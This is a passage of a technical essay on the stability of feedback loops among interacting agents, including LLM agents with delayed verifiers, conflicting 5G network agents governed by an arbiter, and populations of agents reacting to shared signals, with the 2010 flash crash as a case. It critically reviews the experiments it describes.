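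A hypothetical network of two agents shows how the model works. The agents listen to each other and to one source that is always right, so L has 2 in both diagonal entries and −1 in the other two. Any pair of errors is the sum of a part that the agents share and a part that is equal and opposite. L multiplies the shared part by 1 and the opposite part by 3. Neither part affects the other, so one can analyse each as if it were a single agent. Mathematicians call such independent parts modes, and a larger network has one for every agent, provided that influence is equally strong in both directions. If L multiplies a mode by μ, then without the faulty push its size x follows

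x(t+1) = (1 − ημ) x(t) − ηκ x(t−δ)

The mode with the smallest μ limits the dose when the delay is two rounds or more. (This assumes that ημ is between 0 and 1 for every mode.) In the example, this is the shared error, which fades slowly because neither agent can correct it by listening to the other. For a delay of two rounds, the condition is

ηκ < (√(a² + 4) − a)/2, where a = 1 − ημ

With η = 0.2, the limit on ηκ is 0.677 for the shared error and 0.820 for the opposite error, so the dose κ must stay below about 3.39. As the agents' own pull toward the truth weakens, a approaches 1 and the limit approaches 0.618, which is the limit for a single agent with the same delay. With a delay of one round, the limit is 1 for every mode.

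Agents that stay below the limit can still settle on wrong beliefs. If faulty agents push both agents with g = 1, the shared error settles at 1/(1 + κ). A larger dose brings it closer to zero, but the stability limit on κ keeps it above about 0.23. To lower the error further, an engineer would have to shorten the delay, weaken the push or strengthen the agents' links to the truth.

Messages between agents can be late as well. If they take τ rounds, and verification also takes τ rounds, then both responses act on the same old error:

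x(t+1) = x(t) − η(μ + κ) x(t−τ)

This is the equation for a single delayed correction, with b = η(μ + κ), so b must stay below 2 sin(π/(4τ + 2)). The mode with the largest μ now sets the limit. In the two-agent example with τ = 2, the agents' responses to each other and to the source contribute 0.6 to b, and the limit is 0.618, so the largest safe dose falls from 3.39 to 0.09.

The first version of Itkin's paper concluded that equal delays are the worst design. The revision withdraws this as a general rule, and exceptions are easy to find. For example, with ημ = 0.8 and ηκ = 0.1, the loop is stable when both delays are one round and unstable when the communication delay alone rises to two.

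Itkin also uses the model to decide where to place a limited number of trusted correctors. The method adds them one at a time, each where it most reduces a measure of the network's remaining error. Itkin proves that this achieves at least 63% of the best possible reduction. In the first version's example, with 15 agents in three tightly connected groups, eight correctors reduced the measure from 9.1 to 2.3. Random placement reduced it to 2.5, so careful placement made little difference there. Itkin has not tried the method with language models.

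These limits may not hold if influence is stronger in one direction than the other. Matsunaga's more general result covers a simple case in which two agents respond to each other with opposite signs, so correcting one disturbs the other. The ceiling on b then becomes 2 cos((dπ + |φ|)/(2d + 1)), where the angle φ measures how much of the correction goes to the wrong agent. At d = 2, an angle of 30° lowers the ceiling from 0.618 to 0.416. At 90°, the whole correction goes to the wrong agent, and no positive b is stable.

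### A simulation and an imposed rule

Itkin first checked the dose limit in a simulation of eight agents on a random network, without any language models. The verifier's correction levelled off for large errors, so the swings could not grow forever. For delays of one, two and three rounds, the formula predicted sustained oscillation above doses of 16.30, 10.21 and 7.45, and in the simulation it began at 16.57, 10.38 and 7.57. Each figure is about 1.7% above the prediction. This constant gap may reflect the spacing of the doses Itkin tried, and in the revision Itkin claims only that the onset is near the prediction at the resolution of the search. The result supports the algebra, but it isn't evidence about how language models respond to a verifier, because the simulation has the model's equation built into it.

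The next experiment put language models into the loop. Three agents estimated quiz-style quantities with known values and saw one another's estimates. A separate program computed a suggestion for each agent by taking its current estimate and subtracting half the error of an earlier estimate. Itkin prompted the agents to follow the suggestions and their peers and to use no outside knowledge. For each of six models, Itkin ran eight questions three times at each delay and counted the runs in which the average estimate was clearly too high at one point and clearly too low at another.

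| Model | Overshoot with a delay of 5 | Overshoot with a delay of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 96% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 0% |
| Phi-4 | 96% | 4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 58% | 0% |

The first version gave these delays as 6 and 1, which were the labels in the saved data. The actual delays are 5 and 0, because the program counted back from the round it was about to produce, so label 1 meant the current estimate and label 6 meant an estimate five rounds old. The main comparison still holds. A correction of b = 0.5 is below the ceiling of 2 for a delay of zero and above the ceiling of 0.285 for a delay of five, so the theory still predicts one stable setting and one unstable one. But the first version was wrong to claim that the loop was stable only when both the correction and the delay were small. A correction of 1.5 with label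 1 is stable under the true ceiling of 2, though it looked unstable when the ceiling seemed to be 1. An agent that applied this correction exactly would halve its error every round while alternating between too high and too low.

The overshoot counts fit the prediction but can't confirm the threshold, because a stable correction can also overshoot. At a delay of five, agents that followed a stable correction of 0.2 would take an error from 1 to −0.2 in six rounds. Testing the threshold would require several values of b on either side of 0.285 and enough rounds to see whether the swings grow or fade. Each of these runs recorded only 22 states, and one full swing takes about 20 rounds at this delay.

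The spread of the errors over time gives similar results. For Qwen3.6-35B, the standard deviation was 4.8 times as large at the longer delay, and it rose on all eight questions. It also rose on every question for four other models, but the result for Mistral-Nemo was not statistically significant. However, the original plan excluded runs in which the estimates barely moved. This left two of the five successful models with no runs at the shorter delay, so the planned comparison was impossible for them. Itkin now describes the analysis of all runs as exploratory. There is also some doubt about the set-up, because the saved records list three faulty agents, while the available program uses one by default.

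More fundamentally, the experimenter supplied the feedback law. The program had the true answer, measured the old error exactly and corrected a fixed fraction of it, and the prompt told the agents to cooperate. The experiment therefore shows that language models can pass on a delayed correction well enough to produce the swings it implies. In ordinary verification, another model reads an answer and writes a comment, so nobody sets b, and the response may not be proportional to the error. Mistral-Nemo's lower figure suggests that the models differed in how closely they followed the rule even when instructed to. The first version claimed that deployed agents would be more stable than the equation predicts because they use their own judgment. The revision also withdraws this claim, since the experiment didn't test agents in ordinary use.

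### Factual questions

In the first version's debates on factual questions, a longer delay did not seem to cause oscillation. The first version argued that agents can't overshoot the truth, because an answer's distance from it can't be negative. The revision shows that this argument fails if something keeps pushing the agents away from the truth. Let p be the distance from the truth. Suppose each round adds 1 to p and subtracts the value p had one round earlier, up to a maximum of 2, without letting p go below zero. Starting from zero, p then repeats the sequence 0, 1, 2, 2, 1, 0. The revision calls the original factual debates inconclusive because the samples were small and selected, the delay labels were wrong and the controls departed from the plan.

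Itkin ran a larger study on September 13–15, 2026, with 400 new questions, half from PsiloQA and half from TruthfulQA, two collections used to test models for false statements. Three agents, all running a Qwen 3.8 model, debated each question alongside four simulated peers that always gave wrong answers. Another copy of the model served as a verifier with access to written evidence, which for TruthfulQA included the reference answer. It commented either on the agents' latest answers or on answers five rounds older. Each debate ran for 48 states, and the study logged all 226,800 model requests.

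The main measure was how much the share of wrong answers fluctuated over the last 24 states. It required scoring every answer as right (0) or wrong (1), but the agents could also abstain, which is neither. Suppose all three agents give the right answer in half the rounds and abstain in the others. The fluctuation is zero if abstentions count as right and 0.5, the largest possible value, if they count as wrong. About a fifth of the answers in the last 24 states had no score, and 94% of those were abstentions.

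Itkin therefore calculated the result under the most extreme ways of filling in the missing scores. The average change in fluctuation from the shorter delay to the longer one could lie anywhere between −0.211 and +0.213 for PsiloQA, and between −0.142 and +0.134 for TruthfulQA, so the study could not determine whether delay increased or reduced the fluctuations. More questions of the same kind would not have helped, because these ranges come from missing scores and not from a small sample. Restricting the analysis to fully scored questions would have left 3 from PsiloQA and 15 from TruthfulQA, and the model's behavior would have determined which ones remained.

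A later analysis treated abstention as a separate outcome and measured how much the share of clearly wrong answers fluctuated. The longer delay changed this fluctuation by +0.003 for PsiloQA (95% interval −0.008 to 0.013) and +0.002 for TruthfulQA (−0.005 to 0.009). If the scoring is right, a large average effect on clearly wrong answers is unlikely in this set-up. But Itkin chose the measure after seeing earlier results, and a language model, rather than independent human judges, decided most of the answers that the automatic scoring had left open. On TruthfulQA, the agents abstained slightly less often at the longer delay (11.6% of the time instead of 12.8%), but this does not mean that they were right more often.

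The type of feedback may explain why fact-checking tolerates delay better than the numerical task. The program in the numerical experiment told agents how far to move, and that advice goes out of date as soon as they move. A verifier that gives the correct answer tells them where to end up, which stays valid however late it arrives. In the drafting example, "cut 70 words" causes overshoot when it comes two rounds late, but "aim for 1,200 words" does not. The factual study did not compare these two kinds of feedback, so it can't show whether the difference explains the result.

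## Opposed objectives acting on a shared resource

A verifier that corrects another agent's errors creates negative feedback, but two agents that oppose each other's actions create positive feedback, because their two negative responses multiply to a positive loop gain.

Suppose one agent sets a quota, the maximum capacity for one group of a phone network's users, and another sets a cap on the capacity of the whole network. When the cap falls, the first agent protects its users by raising the quota 1.5 units for every unit lost. When the quota rises, the second agent treats the extra as waste and cuts the cap by one unit for every unit added. The loop gain is (−1.5) × (−1) = 1.5, so a deviation from equilibrium grows by half on each pass around the loop without changing direction. If the quota starts 2 units too high, the cap falls to 2 units too low, the quota rises to 3 units too high,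 the cap falls to 3 units too low, and the quota rises to 4.5 units too high. If the quota starts 2 units too low, the quota keeps falling and the cap keeps rising.

This can change if the agents move simultaneously, because each then reacts to the other's old value. If a quota and a cap are both 2 units too high, the quota becomes 3 units too low and the cap 2 units too low, and in the next round both are 3 units too high. These swings depend on the agents jumping straight to their preferred values. If each agent moves only a quarter of the way there each round, deviations in the same direction shrink by more than half per round, while deviations in opposite directions grow by about 6%. With these numbers, the swings would return only if each agent saw the other's moves about 12 rounds late.

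Biologists have studied the same arrangement in pairs of genes that repress each other. Garcia-Guillen and El-Sherif (2025), in *From genes to patterns*, treat the two repressions as a positive loop that ends with one gene on and the other off. *Balancing a genetic toggle switch by real-time feedback control and periodic forcing* explains that a third equilibrium, with both genes weakly active, lies between the two possible outcomes, but it is unstable and the cell moves away from it to one of them. Nikolaev and Sontag (2016), in *Quorum-Sensing Synchronization of Synthetic Toggle Switches*, prove that typical trajectories in one design built on such a pair converge to an equilibrium, whatever the strengths of the links. The proof depends on how the genes and their signals are connected, and a less symmetrical design that they use for comparison can oscillate.

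### Programs that work alone and conflict together

The tutorial slides *Energy Management and Adaptive Behavior* (Abdelzaher, 2008) describe a web server with two automatic policies. One lowers the processor's speed when the server has little to do, and the other admits fewer requests when responses become slow. When the server is quiet, the first policy slows the processor, which makes responses take longer. The second policy then turns requests away, which leaves the server with even less to do, and the cycle repeats. The two policies, each a negative feedback loop on its own, together form a positive loop that steadily reduces throughput.

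Abdelzaher finds such conflicts by drawing an arrow for each effect, marking it plus or minus, and multiplying the signs around every loop. The method needs no measurements, but it gives only the sign of each loop's gain. Abdelzaher also states on one slide that all stable feedback is negative, which is too strong, since a positive loop with a gain below one also recovers from disturbances.

Agents can conflict without having opposed objectives. *Integrating Adaptive Components* (2007) combined two energy-saving policies on a farm of 17 servers, one that switched off idle machines and one that lowered processor voltage. Each saved energy alone, but together they raised consumption. Abdelzaher's diagram for this pair shows a negative feedback loop that may still be unstable, so multiplying the signs of its links would not have been enough to show that the pair was stable.

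A second agent can even reverse the effect of the first one's actions. *Interaction*, a chapter of the textbook *Advanced PID Control* (2006), gives an example with two controllers, each of which has one input to adjust and one output to hold steady. Raising the first input by one unit eventually raises both outputs by one unit. The second controller responds by cutting its own input, and every unit of that cut lowers the first output by two. If the second controller cuts its input by k units for each unit of error, the net effect on the first output is

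(1 − k)/(1 + k)

With k = 0 the effect is 1, the same as in a test of the first controller alone. With k = 1.6 the effect is −0.23, so the first controller's corrections push its output away from the target.

The chapter also shows how to predict the reversal with an index devised by Bristol, which is negative when the product of the two cross-effects is larger than the product of the two direct effects. If each controller holds its own output exactly on target, the ratio of these products is also the loop gain between the controllers, which is (2 × 1)/(1 × 1) = 2 in this example. The corresponding failure in the phone network would be a quota increase that prompts such a deep cut in the cap that the protected users end up worse off.

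### The 5G experiment

*Taming the Agentic RAN* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) describes a pair of agents like this, built on a working 5G software system with a simulated radio link. A radio access network (RAN) is the part of a phone network that connects phones to base stations. The base station divides its capacity into 51 resource blocks and serves two slices, which are portions of the network with separate performance targets. Slice 1 should deliver data within 18 milliseconds, and slice 2 should receive at least 8 megabits per second. Each slice has one simulated phone.

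Both agents follow fixed rules and act every 5 seconds. The latency agent adds 2 blocks to slice 1's quota when data arrive late. It may also add 2 blocks to slice 2's quota when throughput is too low, and it lets the quotas drift back when both slices are comfortably within their targets. The energy agent lowers the total cap by 2 blocks when less than 72% of it is in use, and raises it by 2 when more than 92% is in use. If the quotas add up to more than the cap, the base station scales them down in proportion. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang estimate the loop delay at about 7 seconds.

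Every run started with quotas of 22 and 18 blocks and a cap of 48. Over six minutes, the load on slice 1 twice rose from 15 to 22 Mbps and fell back. The table gives the averages of five runs in each of four regimes.

| | No agents | Latency agent only | Both agents | Both agents with arbiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap movement after the first 40 s, in blocks | 0 | 0 | 8.4 | 0.4 |
| Cap movement in the second load cycle | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
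| Movement of slice 1's quota after the first 40 s | 0 | 19.0 | 10.4 | 1.4 |
| Time slice 2 was below its throughput target | 0.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% | 0.3% |
| Time slice 1 was above its latency target | 82.8% | 81.7% | 84.5% | 92.9% |

The cap stayed constant when only the latency agent was active but changed when both agents were. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang conclude that the instability comes from the interaction between the agents and that neither produces it alone.

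### The agent that never ran alone

The latency agent can't change the cap, so its result would be zero whatever the dynamics were. The informative control would be running the energy agent alone, which the paper doesn't report.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of that control's result. In a calibration test, 13 blocks carried 17.0 Mbps and 38 blocks carried 43.1 Mbps, or between 1.13 and 1.31 Mbps per block. Two phones that each receive 15 Mbps therefore use about 23 to 26 blocks. The energy agent alone would lower the cap from 48 blocks to between 30 and 36 before usage reached 72% of the cap, a movement of 12 to 18 blocks. With both agents active, the cap moved 18.8 blocks over the full run.

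The same calculation applies to the second load cycle, which Hashemi Natanzi and Tang offer as evidence that the instability recurs. At 1.31 Mbps per block, the energy agent alone would raise the cap from 30 to 32 when the load rose and lower it again afterwards. At 1.13 Mbps, it would leave the cap at 36 throughout. The cap would therefore be expected to move by 2 blocks or not at all. With both agents, the movement in the five runs was 0, 2, 0, 2 and 6 blocks. The average of 2 blocks is a single step of the energy agent, and only the last run seems to need another explanation.

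This calculation ignores measurement noise. It also can't explain most of the 8.4 blocks of movement after the first 40 seconds, because the cap would nearly have finished falling by then. There may well be some interaction, but an energy agent that simply follows the load could have produced much of the result.

Other rows of the table also fit poorly with strong positive feedback. If cuts in the cap led the latency agent to request more, slice 1's quota should have moved further when both agents were active, but it moved about half as far. An upper limit on the quota could have hidden some of the effect. Latency hardly responded to the quota. With the latency agent alone, the quota moved 19 blocks even after the first 40 seconds, yet slice 1 missed its target 81.7% of the time, compared with 82.8% when the quota stayed at 22. The simulated radio produced long and irregular delays in every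 regime, so the latency agent nearly always had reason to request more, whatever the energy agent did.

A loop exists only if the cap affects latency and the quota affects the energy agent. Neither link is guaranteed. The energy agent observes how many blocks the phones use, so a larger quota for slice 1 lowers that number only if slice 1 takes blocks that slice 2 would have used and leaves them idle. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang assume that both responses are negative under heavy load and that the loop gain is above one, but they measured neither response.

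Slice 2's throughput shortage was worse with the latency agent alone, so the interaction didn't cause it. The quotas don't explain it well either. Even if slice 1's quota had grown to 48 blocks under a cap of 48, proportional scaling would have left slice 2 with 13 blocks, enough for 17 Mbps, twice its target.

The simulator may be part of the cause. In the calibration tests, one phone sometimes lost its throughput because the computer could not keep up with two simulated radios. This happened mainly at high loads, but also under some uneven quotas at lower loads. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang reply that processor use averaged about 10% during the agent runs, far below the 64–71% they saw in those failures. But the 10% is an average over a group of cores, while the 64–71% is for particular threads. One thread at 65% on a group of eight otherwise idle cores would average about 8%.

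Brach del Prever, Mohamadi and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN*, ran each program alone. (O-RAN is a set of open standards that lets control programs from different companies run on one network.) One program reduced the number of blocks each slice received to save energy, and the other increased it to raise throughput. They recorded how often each program produced each allocation, then predicted the joint result by averaging the two distributions, weighted by how often each program acted. If one acts every 2 seconds and the other every 10, the weights are 5/6 and 1/6.

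The prediction was fairly close. On a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap, the two programs' own allocations differed by 0.99. The predicted and measured allocations differed by 0.21 when both programs acted every second, and by 0.29 and 0.45 at unequal rates. For throughput, the difference was never above 0.17. Most of the joint behaviour therefore seems to come from each program overwriting the other's setting, without much effect on how the other decides. Such overwriting can make a setting jump back and forth even without feedback. However, the comparison can't distinguish a regular swing from a random one, because a distribution contains no information about the order of events. Brach del Prever and colleagues also warn that the method may fail when feedback between programs is strong.

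### From an unstable equilibrium to a cycle

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also argue mathematically that their agents must oscillate. If the gain is above one, the equilibrium is unstable, so the system can't stay near it. The agents move in fixed steps between fixed limits, so the system has finitely many states, and a deterministic system with finitely many states must eventually repeat itself. They conclude that the system enters a limit cycle.

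The last step of the proof doesn't follow. A system can repeat itself by staying in one state forever, and this state need not be the unstable equilibrium. In the quota and cap example, the drift ends when the quota reaches its maximum or the cap its minimum. Each agent may keep requesting a move it can't make, but nothing changes. The gene pair likewise settles with one gene on after leaving its middle equilibrium. A cycle is still possible if delays keep the agents moving together, but the proof would have to rule out these resting states. The published sketch leaves the full argument to a later version.

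The argument also implies that the cycle's size is at least the step size times the loop delay, with the delay measured in control periods and rounded up. Here that minimum is 2 × ⌈7/5⌉ = 4 blocks. In the second load cycle, four of the five runs fell below it.

Controllers can remain in conflict without any oscillation. In a simulation in *Interaction*, two identical controllers drive motors on a common shaft, and each adjusts its motor's torque until it measures the right speed. A brief measurement error in the second controller shifts load toward the first motor, and the second motor ends up braking. The two torques still add up to the right total, so the speed returns to its target and neither controller has an error left to correct. The shift in how the motors split the torque has a growth factor of exactly one, so it neither grows nor decays. Monitoring only the speed would not reveal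 that one motor is working against the other.

Language-model agents with opposed goals can also reach a standoff. Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources*, had two agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 propose settings for the generators and batteries of a simulated power grid. One agent tried to minimise cost, and the other tried to preserve reserves. A fixed rule averaged their proposals and gave more weight to the agent that had conceded more. In the trial that Poudel and colleagues describe in detail, the agents had not agreed after 10 rounds. The cost agent kept proposing to discharge the batteries and the reserve agent kept proposing to charge them, and the reserve agent reduced its flexibility setting from 0.3 to 0.02. In another trial, the agents negotiated directly and agreed in five rounds. The agents negotiated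 settings for only a single hour, and the grid did not respond between rounds, so the trials provide little evidence about stability once the settings take effect.

### An arbiter with three checks

To stop the conflict in the 5G system, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang put an arbiter called AURA between the agents and the base station. Each agent submits a proposed change, and the arbiter admits it only if it passes three checks:

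- Feasibility: after the change, the quotas must add up to no more than the cap, the cap must not exceed the 51 blocks available, and slice 1's quota must stay above a floor.
- Dwell time: nobody has changed the same variable in the past 8 seconds.
- Deadband: the change is at least one block.

When proposals conflict, the arbiter gives priority to those that restore a latency target, then those that raise throughput, then those that save energy. It returns each rejected proposal with the reason, and it needs no information about how the agents decide.

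The convergence argument starts from the dwell time of 8 seconds, which is longer than the estimated loop delay of 7. An agent that changes a variable has therefore already seen the effect of the last change to it, so it can't overshoot by repeating a correction that hasn't yet taken effect. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang then argue that every admitted change improves the most important unmet objective without harming a more important one that is already met. Because the number of states is finite, these improvements must eventually end.

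Both parts of the argument have gaps. The dwell time applies to each variable separately, so the energy agent may cut the cap one second after a quota change whose effects it hasn't seen. The feasibility check doesn't measure latency or throughput, so, contrary to the argument, the arbiter will accept an energy-saving cut that makes data arrive late as long as the quotas still fit under the cap. The delay estimate is also uncertain, because only the time needed to enforce a change, about 0.265 seconds, was measured. The rest is the 5-second control period, a guess of about one second for observation, and rounding up.

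A dwell time can't bring a positive loop gain below one. With decisions every 5 seconds and a dwell time of 8 seconds, each variable can change at most once every 10 seconds. Two agents that drive each other toward a limit would still reach it, but about half as fast.

The arbiter's log suggests that the system settled mainly because of the feasibility check, which accounted for 537 of the 548 rejections in the five runs. The dwell time accounted for the other 11. The deadband rejected nothing, because the agents' steps of 2 blocks were always larger than its threshold. The quotas initially totaled 40 blocks under a cap of 48, leaving 8 blocks of slack. Two quota increases and two cap cuts use up this slack, leaving quotas of 26 and 18 under a cap of 44, which Hashemi Natanzi and Tang give as the settled state. The cap then stops moving because the latency agent can't add a block and the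 energy agent can't remove one.

Rejection counts can't show what would have happened without a check. The 11 dwell-time rejections may have mattered early in a run. Also, if the arbiter tests feasibility first, a proposal that fails both checks is counted only as infeasible. Separating the effects would require one set of runs with only the feasibility check and another with only the dwell time. Without those runs, the experiment gives little reason to think the correction for delay helped.

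Waiting may still help in similar conflicts. Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2026), in *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN*, simulated a coverage program and an energy-saving program that made opposite requests for transmit power. Their conflict manager accounted for the chance that the network would recover without help before intervening, which reduced unnecessary interventions by 30%. Some of these conflicts evidently resolve on their own, whereas a runaway feedback loop would not.

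### What the arbiter cost

With the arbiter, slice 1, which the latency agent was meant to protect, missed its target 92.9% of the time, more often than in any other regime. A smaller quota can't be the reason, since slice 1 averaged about 25.5 blocks, compared with 22 without agents. When Hashemi Natanzi and Tang fixed the allocation at the arbiter's settled values and ran the system without agents, slice 1 missed its target 87.0% of the time. They suggest that frequent updates to the quota table may account for the difference of about 6 percentage points, but they haven't tested this.

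The energy agent also did worse under the arbiter, which held the cap, a proxy for energy use, near 44. The agent's own rule would probably have brought it to between 30 and 36. A fixed allocation with no agents supplied slice 2 just as well and met slice 1's latency target more often, though its cap was slightly higher.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang propose letting an agent request a larger quota and a larger cap in one step, which the present arbiter can't process. This would free the latency agent, which got stuck at 44 blocks. It might not reduce latency in this testbed, though. When the same agent ran alone, it enlarged the quota freely, and slice 1 was still late 81.7% of the time.

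## Many agents reacting to the same signal

When several agents correct the same error in a shared resource, their corrections add up. Even if each correction is small, the total can be large enough to destabilise the loop.

Suppose a group of agents manages a pool of servers. Each agent reads a report that is two rounds old, then removes 5% of any excess it sees or adds 5% of any shortfall. With this delay, the pool is stable only if the agents' combined correction stays below 61.8%. Twelve agents together correct by 60%, and a disturbance slowly dies out. Thirteen correct by 65%, and each swing is about 16% larger than the one a full cycle earlier. All thirteen run the same program, and removing any one of them would make the pool stable again.

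Any one of these agents, tested alone, would bring the pool smoothly back to its target, using less than a tenth of the correction the loop can take before it becomes unstable. The test would not show how many copies can safely run together, which also depends on the delay in the reports. The pool could support 39 agents if the reports were up to date, but only 5 if they were five rounds old.

### Different strengths and different timing

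If all the agents have the same delay, stability depends only on the total of their corrections, so variety among them doesn't automatically help. Six agents that correct by 2% and seven that correct by 8% add up to 0.68, which is unstable. An agent that responds in the opposite direction reduces the total. If one of the 8% agents instead added 5% of any excess, the total would be 0.55.

Differences in timing change the sum itself, because corrections that arrive at different points of a swing partly cancel. With agent i correcting by bᵢ after a delay of dᵢ rounds, the error follows

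e(t+1) = e(t) − Σ bᵢ e(t−dᵢ)

Suppose four of the thirteen agents now react after one round, five after two and four after three. At the stability boundary, a swing takes ten rounds, so a correction that is one round early or late is 36° out of step. Only cos 36°, or 81%, of it adds to the corrections that arrive on time, and the remaining parts of the early and late corrections cancel each other. The thirteen agents then act like about 11.5 synchronised agents, so their effective total is 0.57 and the pool is stable.

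This works because the average delay is still two rounds. If six of the twelve agents in the stable group had a delay of four rounds instead of two, the group's delays would be more varied, but the group would become unstable.

### Headcount and capacity

Whether a larger group means a higher gain depends on the resource. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, the Gradient Institute expects population-scale failures where agents operate through public infrastructure with no central authority. A simple hypothetical example is a group of buyer agents that switch between sellers.

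In a simple example, 1,000 buyer agents are divided between two equally good providers, and each buyer checks a status page that is two rounds old. For every customer a provider has above an even split, each of its buyers becomes 0.1 percentage points more likely to leave in that round. An excess of 40 gives each buyer a 4% chance of leaving, and about 20 of them go. This corrects about half the excess, so the split evens out again.

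With 1,400 buyers following the same rule, the correction is about 0.7. Buyers now surge from one provider to the other and back, and the swings grow until they reach the limit on how many buyers can move. If both providers had also expanded their capacity by 40%, each extra customer would lengthen the wait by less, and the correction would still be about 0.5. Stability therefore depends on the number of agents relative to the capacity of whatever they share.

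### Delayed punishment in a population of 240

In the May 2026 study of delayed punishment, Itkin modelled a population in which agents gain by breaking rules and an authority punishes them on the basis of old information. Let x be the share of agents that break the rules, whom Itkin calls radical. It changes at the rate

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[a − C p(x(t−Δ))]

Here a is the advantage of breaking the rules, C is the cost of being punished, and p is the probability of punishment. This probability rises along an S-shaped curve with the share of radical agents that the authority observed a time Δ earlier. The population is in equilibrium when the expected punishment equals the advantage, so that p(x*) = a/C. Without a delay this equilibrium is stable. It stops being stable when the delay exceeds

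Δ_c = π/(2C x*(1 − x*) p′(x*))

This is the π/(2k) limit for a continuous correction, with k replaced by the strength of the population's response to the delayed signal. In one of Itkin's numerical examples, a is 2, C is 7 and 63% of agents break the rules at equilibrium. The response strength is then about 3.3, so the critical delay is 0.47 time units. A steeper punishment curve would shorten the critical delay.

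Itkin proves that, for every S-shaped curve of the type used in the model, the swings stay bounded and grow gradually from zero as the delay passes its critical value. The second result is more useful, because a share can't go below zero or above one anyway.

Itkin then simulated 240 agents on a network of six communities for 500 rounds. In each round, each agent chose to be loyal, moderate or radical, and the authority responded to an average of everyone's past activity. Itkin compared three kinds of agent. Fixed-policy agents chose at random with constant probabilities, reactive agents followed a threshold rule based on current signals, and learning agents adjusted to their own rewards and punishments. The table gives the share of 50 runs that Itkin classed as "runaway".

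| Delay in rounds | Fixed policy | Reactive | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 4 | 0% | 80% | 18% |
| 8 | 0% | 96% | 32% |
| 14 | 0% | 96% | 50% |
| 20 | 0% | 96% | 66% |

A run counts as "runaway" here if the radical share exceeded 40% at some point in its second half. The term does not imply growth without limit, and the radical share in these runs averaged no more than 30% over that half. The percentage of runs that count as runaway depends heavily on the cut-off. For reactive agents at a delay of 20, it is 100% with a cut-off of 30% and 64% with a cut-off of 50%.

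The reactive agents give the clearest result. They were stable in every run without a delay and in 90% of runs with a two-round delay, but 62% of runs with a three-round delay crossed the cut-off. The zeros for fixed-policy agents were certain in advance, because these agents chose the radical action only 8% of the time whatever the authority did. Those zeros confirm only that the loop needs agents that respond to the signal.

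Itkin concludes that learning partly protects against delay because the learners remember past punishment. This is plausible, but the learners also differed from the other agents in taking a random action 8% of the time, and even without a delay fewer than half of their runs were stable. The study never mixed the three kinds of agent, so it doesn't show how many reactive agents a population can include and remain stable. Because the authority averages the agents' activity, that limit would depend mainly on the reactive agents' share of the population, not their number.

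We can infer little about language models from these learners. Each learner kept a table of values for three actions in 36 situations and updated it after every round, so 240 learners could come to behave differently as their experiences differed. A deployed language model usually has fixed weights, and its experience is limited to the text in its context or in a memory file. Copies of the same model therefore begin with the same policy. Depending on its instructions, a language-model agent could behave like any of Itkin's three types, so the 66% figure doesn't estimate how often such agents would cross the cut-off. But the mechanism, in which agents respond sharply and in unison to an out-of-date signal, also applies to language models.

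### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

Financial markets provide the best-documented case of programs reacting to shared signals. On May 6, 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The official account is a joint report by staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), dated September 30, 2010 (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*). *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes it at length.

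Investors were already nervous about Greece's finances, and by 2 p.m. Eastern time the Dow Jones index was down about 1.5%, according to the SEC. At 2:32, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion in all. Its program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. A passage of the report, reprinted in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), compares this with an earlier sale by the same trader, which combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time. The first 75,000 contracts of that earlier sale took more than five hours to sell, compared with 20 minutes on May 6.

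A rule that follows volume can create positive feedback, because its sales lead to more trading and the extra volume leads to more sales. At 9% of volume, this loop alone would run away only if each contract sold led to more than about 11 contracts of trading in the next minute. According to the report, as quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, high-frequency traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts in the 14 seconds after 2:45:13 but bought only about 200 on balance, which it calls a "hot potato" effect. Volume was therefore a poor measure of real demand, but these figures don't show how much of the trading the fund's sales had caused.

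By 2:45:28, the buy orders waiting in the E-mini market had fallen below 1% of their level that morning. The exchange's automatic safeguard then paused trading for five seconds, after which prices stabilised and began to recover. Individual shares were still falling, and many retail investors' stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price drops to a set level, added to the selling when there were few buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels.

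The cause is still in dispute. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, replied that the fund's contracts were only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9% of the volume while it was selling. The second figure is weak evidence that the selling was harmless, because the program aimed to sell 9% of volume and would have sold more if volume had risen. Several market participants quoted in Euromoney's *Securities trading* also disagreed that the sale caused the crash. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) wrote that there was "no one culprit". Of the later studies Kirilenko and colleagues list, one suggests that the link between futures prices and the matching index fund broke down, and another finds abnormal order patterns hours before the crash.

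The timing suggests that the size of the sale alone didn't cause the damage. The program had sold only about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, so it sold the other 40,000 or so after the pause, while buyers were returning and the market was recovering. These later sales did far less damage than the earlier ones, which came while buyers were withdrawing.

A change in the high-frequency traders' behaviour doesn't explain the crash either. Kirilenko and colleagues examined every E-mini transaction on May 6 and the three days before. High-frequency traders tended to buy during seconds when the price rose and sell during seconds when it fell, and this pattern was the same during the crash as on the earlier days. The pattern for slower market makers did change. Together, the two groups never held a net position of more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. An earlier version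 of the paper concluded that high-frequency traders didn't trigger the crash, but that their response to the selling made prices more volatile.

### Language models as traders

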